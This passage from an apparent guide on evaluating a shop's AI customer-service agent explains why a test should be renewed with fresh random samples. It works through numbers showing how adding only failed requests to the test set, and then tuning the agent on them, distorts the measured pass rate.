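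The new sample should be drawn at random from recent requests, with answers checked against current policy. The shop can run both its current agent and the proposed version on it, which keeps the comparison fair even though the cases are new. The developers should record the scores before they read the failures, and draw another sample for the next estimate. The main drawback is that this takes reviewers' time every month or quarter.

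Many teams instead renew a test by adding the requests that the agent got wrong. This is a sensible way to extend the regression set, but it would bias the live sample. Suppose the shop starts with 400 random requests, of which agent A passes 304, or 76%. Over four months, the developers add 200 failed requests and no successful ones. If the agent stays the same and fails them all again, it scores 304 out of 600, or 51%, even though customers get the same service as before.

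The bias can later reverse. If the developers tune the agent until it passes 180 of the added cases, the score rises from 51% to 81%, even if most of the fixes help only the customers who sent those requests. Part of the rise may require no fix, because some of the failures were bad luck. If half of the 200 added cases were requests that the agent passes half the time, about 50 would pass on the next run with no change to the agent.
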